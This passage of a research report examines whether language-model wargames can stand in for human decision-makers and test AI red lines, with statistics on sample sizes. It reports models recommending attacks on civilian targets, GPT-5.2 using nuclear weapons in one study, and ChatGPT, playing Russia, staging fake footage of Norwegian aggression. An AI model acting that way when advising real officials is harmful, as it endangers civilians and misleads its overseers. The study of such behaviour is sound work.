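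LLaMA-3.1 attacked a civilian target in two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. With only 30 games, these figures are rough. Gemini-2.5's result of five games out of 30, for example, is consistent with a true rate from about 6 to 35 per cent.

LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per game, or about 1.4 per cent of its actions if its six countries took the maximum of 252 (three each on all 14 turns). At that rate, an officer who approved 100 recommendations from such a system without checking them would have about a 75 per cent chance of attacking at least one civilian target, assuming the errors were independent. A regulator who set a limit on breaches would have to specify whether it applied per game or per action.

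The models also chose more harmful targets as the war went on, so a short test could miss some of the danger. By Drinkall's rough estimates, a strike on a civilian or dual-use target would have killed an average of 16.5 civilians in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, averaging 15 to 17 per game. Some of these might be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the harm to civilians, so a ban on attacking hospitals would not address most of the difficult decisions.

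Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison, so the study cannot show whether officers would have done better. Its most useful finding is that models differ in how often they recommend unlawful attacks, so an army's choice of model affects how often it will have to stop such recommendations.

### Comparing models with people

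*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with people, which Drinkall did not do, although the people were American graduate students rather than officials. The students had played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus received the same briefings and chose from the same lists of options. Some of these models also have successors now.

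In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. This was little or no better than chance, because each list had three to six options and random choices would have matched the students' between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

Part of the fall may come from how the researchers prompted the models. The students learned the results of the first round before they played the second, but the published prompt requires both rounds in one answer, so the models may have been responding to a different situation. The study also doesn't report how often two groups of students would have agreed. If that figure were 40 per cent, a model that matched one group half the time would be doing better than another group of students.

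The models mostly justified their choices by citing the need for stability and cooperation. ChatGPT 5.2 did so too, although GPT-5.2 had used nuclear weapons under all of Payne's deadlines. A game's format evidently has a large effect on whether the same family of models seems peaceful or aggressive.

In November 2025, an American research institute directly tested whether a model can stand in for a government by having ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) identifies the model as ChatGPT 4.0, which was already old. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard with a naval escort. When Norway tried to inspect it, ChatGPT blocked the approach with armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN, stopped exports of Arctic oil and staged film of Norwegian "aggression". The attachés found this mixture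 of pressure and deniability realistic, and it divided them over how to respond.

Specialists on Russia thought the player was too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, used a private channel between leaders or reacted out of wounded pride. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia as a set of institutions without describing Vladimir Putin's personality. A better prompt might help, but it would build its writers' theory of Putin into the game, and the results could be no better than that theory.

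### Has anyone varied a rule?

Two other studies from 2026 come closer to the design needed to test a red line. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini as players in a game. In each period, the players chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes were attacking a peaceful opponent, peace, a mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other side attacked. Each model played 20 games under each set of conditions, for a total of 320.

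| Conditions | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65 per cent |
| Three players instead of two | 81 per cent |
| Players know there are exactly ten periods | 100 per cent |
| Players can send public messages | 42.5 per cent |

This condition is the most relevant to red lines because some players used the messages to propose informal rules. The result suggests that communication can restrain models, but it does not show that a ban can, because Chupilkin did not impose a rule or a penalty. A follow-up could test an agreed ban on attacking, with and without a punishment for breaking it.

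The result for games of known length is weak evidence against a temporary ban with a fixed end date, because the models may have been repeating the textbook answer. In that answer, if everyone will attack in the last period, there is no reason to wait in the one before, and so on back to the start. People in similar laboratory games often cooperate until shortly before the end. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the model was repeating what it had read.

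*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) checked simulations of AI policy against records of 1,260 real policies. It tested three older models, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, on predicting which groups a policy would affect and whether it would help or harm them. A single prompt covering every group produced better predictions than separate agents playing the groups. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own hardly improved the predictions, so lively debate between simulated lobbyists and officials does not show that a forecast is accurate.

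Two results from Le and colleagues would help anyone testing the effect of a rule or threshold, though their study did not vary one either. In one test, agents took a particular action in 5.8 per cent of cases when nobody suggested it, 35.5 per cent after another agent argued for it, and 40.5 per cent when the prompt merely listed it as an option. A prompt containing the rule "no AI system may copy itself without permission" also mentions copying. If the version without the ban never mentions it, the ban could appear to cause the behaviour it forbids, so every version should list the same options.

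In a simulation of American controls on chip exports, none of the 77 coalitions that agents proposed included both American and Chinese members. When agents were instructed to seek a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Someone who wanted to show that the two countries could agree on a red line might therefore get that result just by putting it in the instructions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* includes scenarios about arms control and has better safeguards against such effects. It repeats each question, changes the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. A study of red lines could use this method, but it would also have to vary the rule itself.

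### How many runs are enough?

Small numbers of games say little about rare events. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed the final technology because of immediate safety concerns. Suppose teams would actually do so in 7 per cent of games. The chance of seeing no such delay in 43 games would be:

0.93<sup>43</sup> ≈ 4 per cent

That is unlikely but possible, so the games cannot rule out a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of games. To show that a breach happens less than 1 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 300 games without one. In Payne's study, Claude never started an all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 19 per cent.

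Comparing two rules usually takes more games. Suppose players break a precise rule in 10 per cent of games and a vague one in 20 per cent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, and 0.15 is the average of the two breach rates:

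(1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80))² ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 199

Each rule therefore needs about 199 games. With 12 people per session, a human-played version would need almost 4,800 players to compare just two rules. The number depends heavily on how far apart the breach rates are:

| Breach rates under the two rules | Games needed for each rule |
|---|---|
| 40 and 80 per cent | 23 |
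| 10 and 20 per cent | 199 |
| 10 and 15 per cent | 686 |
| 1 and 2 per cent | 2,319 |

The last row matters most for catastrophic risks, where even a 1 per cent breach rate would be alarming. Chupilkin ran 80 games per condition, which was enough to detect the effect of messages. If he added a ban to that version, the same number of games would be enough to reliably detect a fall in attacks from 42.5 to about 22 per cent, but not a much smaller fall.

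### What repetition cannot fix

These calculations assume that the models behave as real governments would. If governments would break a certain rule 30 per cent of the time but a model breaks it only 10 per cent of the time, a hundred runs would typically give an estimate of 10 per cent, plus or minus 6 points. Ten thousand runs would reduce the margin to 0.6 points, but the estimate would still be about 20 points too low. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher with a thumb on the scale, who can weigh a steak a hundred times and get the same false weight.

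Human players are also imperfect stand-ins for real decision-makers, but their mistakes differ and some cancel out, whereas every run of one model has the same bias. Using several models helps only partly, because developers train them on much of the same text.

A biased model could still be useful for comparing rules. Even if it broke every rule less often than governments would, it might correctly show that they would break a vague rule more often than a precise one. This works only if the model reacts to a change in the rules as people would. Lamparth and colleagues provide a little evidence on this by varying three conditions for both human experts and models. Making China more aggressive changed the choices of both groups, while the training of an American weapon's crew had no detectable effect on either. The weapon's accuracy clearly affected the models, but the small sample showed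 no clear effect on the experts. The agreement on two conditions is encouraging, but the study did not test a treaty or a ban.

Panda and Reddie reject replacing human players entirely with models. They call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, arguing that wargames are meant to study human judgement under pressure and that a model's choices are evidence about the model. Human players bring professional habits and loyalties that they may never have put into words, and the discussion after the game helps to reveal them.

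League and Dawson agree that we learn much more about models than about how people would fight from games played only by AI. But they argue that a wargame can study any decision-maker, and that people and AI systems will probably make future decisions together. A simulation of a government that relies on an AI adviser would be unrealistic if it left the adviser out. This is a good argument for including models in exercises about military AI, but it does not show that a model can take the place of a president deciding whether to sign or break a treaty.

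Researchers may never be able to tell how accurately models simulate nuclear war, since there are no real cases to check them against. Red lines for AI are slightly easier to study. Researchers could give models the same crises that officials have already played, such as RAND's exercise about an attack by an unknown culprit, and see whether the models' advice changes with the suspect as the officials' advice did. If it doesn't, running the crisis many more times with models would be of little use.

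Language models can also do useful work that does not require them to behave like real people. Panda and Reddie suggest models could write scenarios, answer players' questions during a game and search the transcripts afterwards, which would make exercises with real officials cheaper. A drafting team could also have several models look for ways around a proposed ban, much as RAND's players found ways to fit large programmes into the Pentagon's rules for faster buying.
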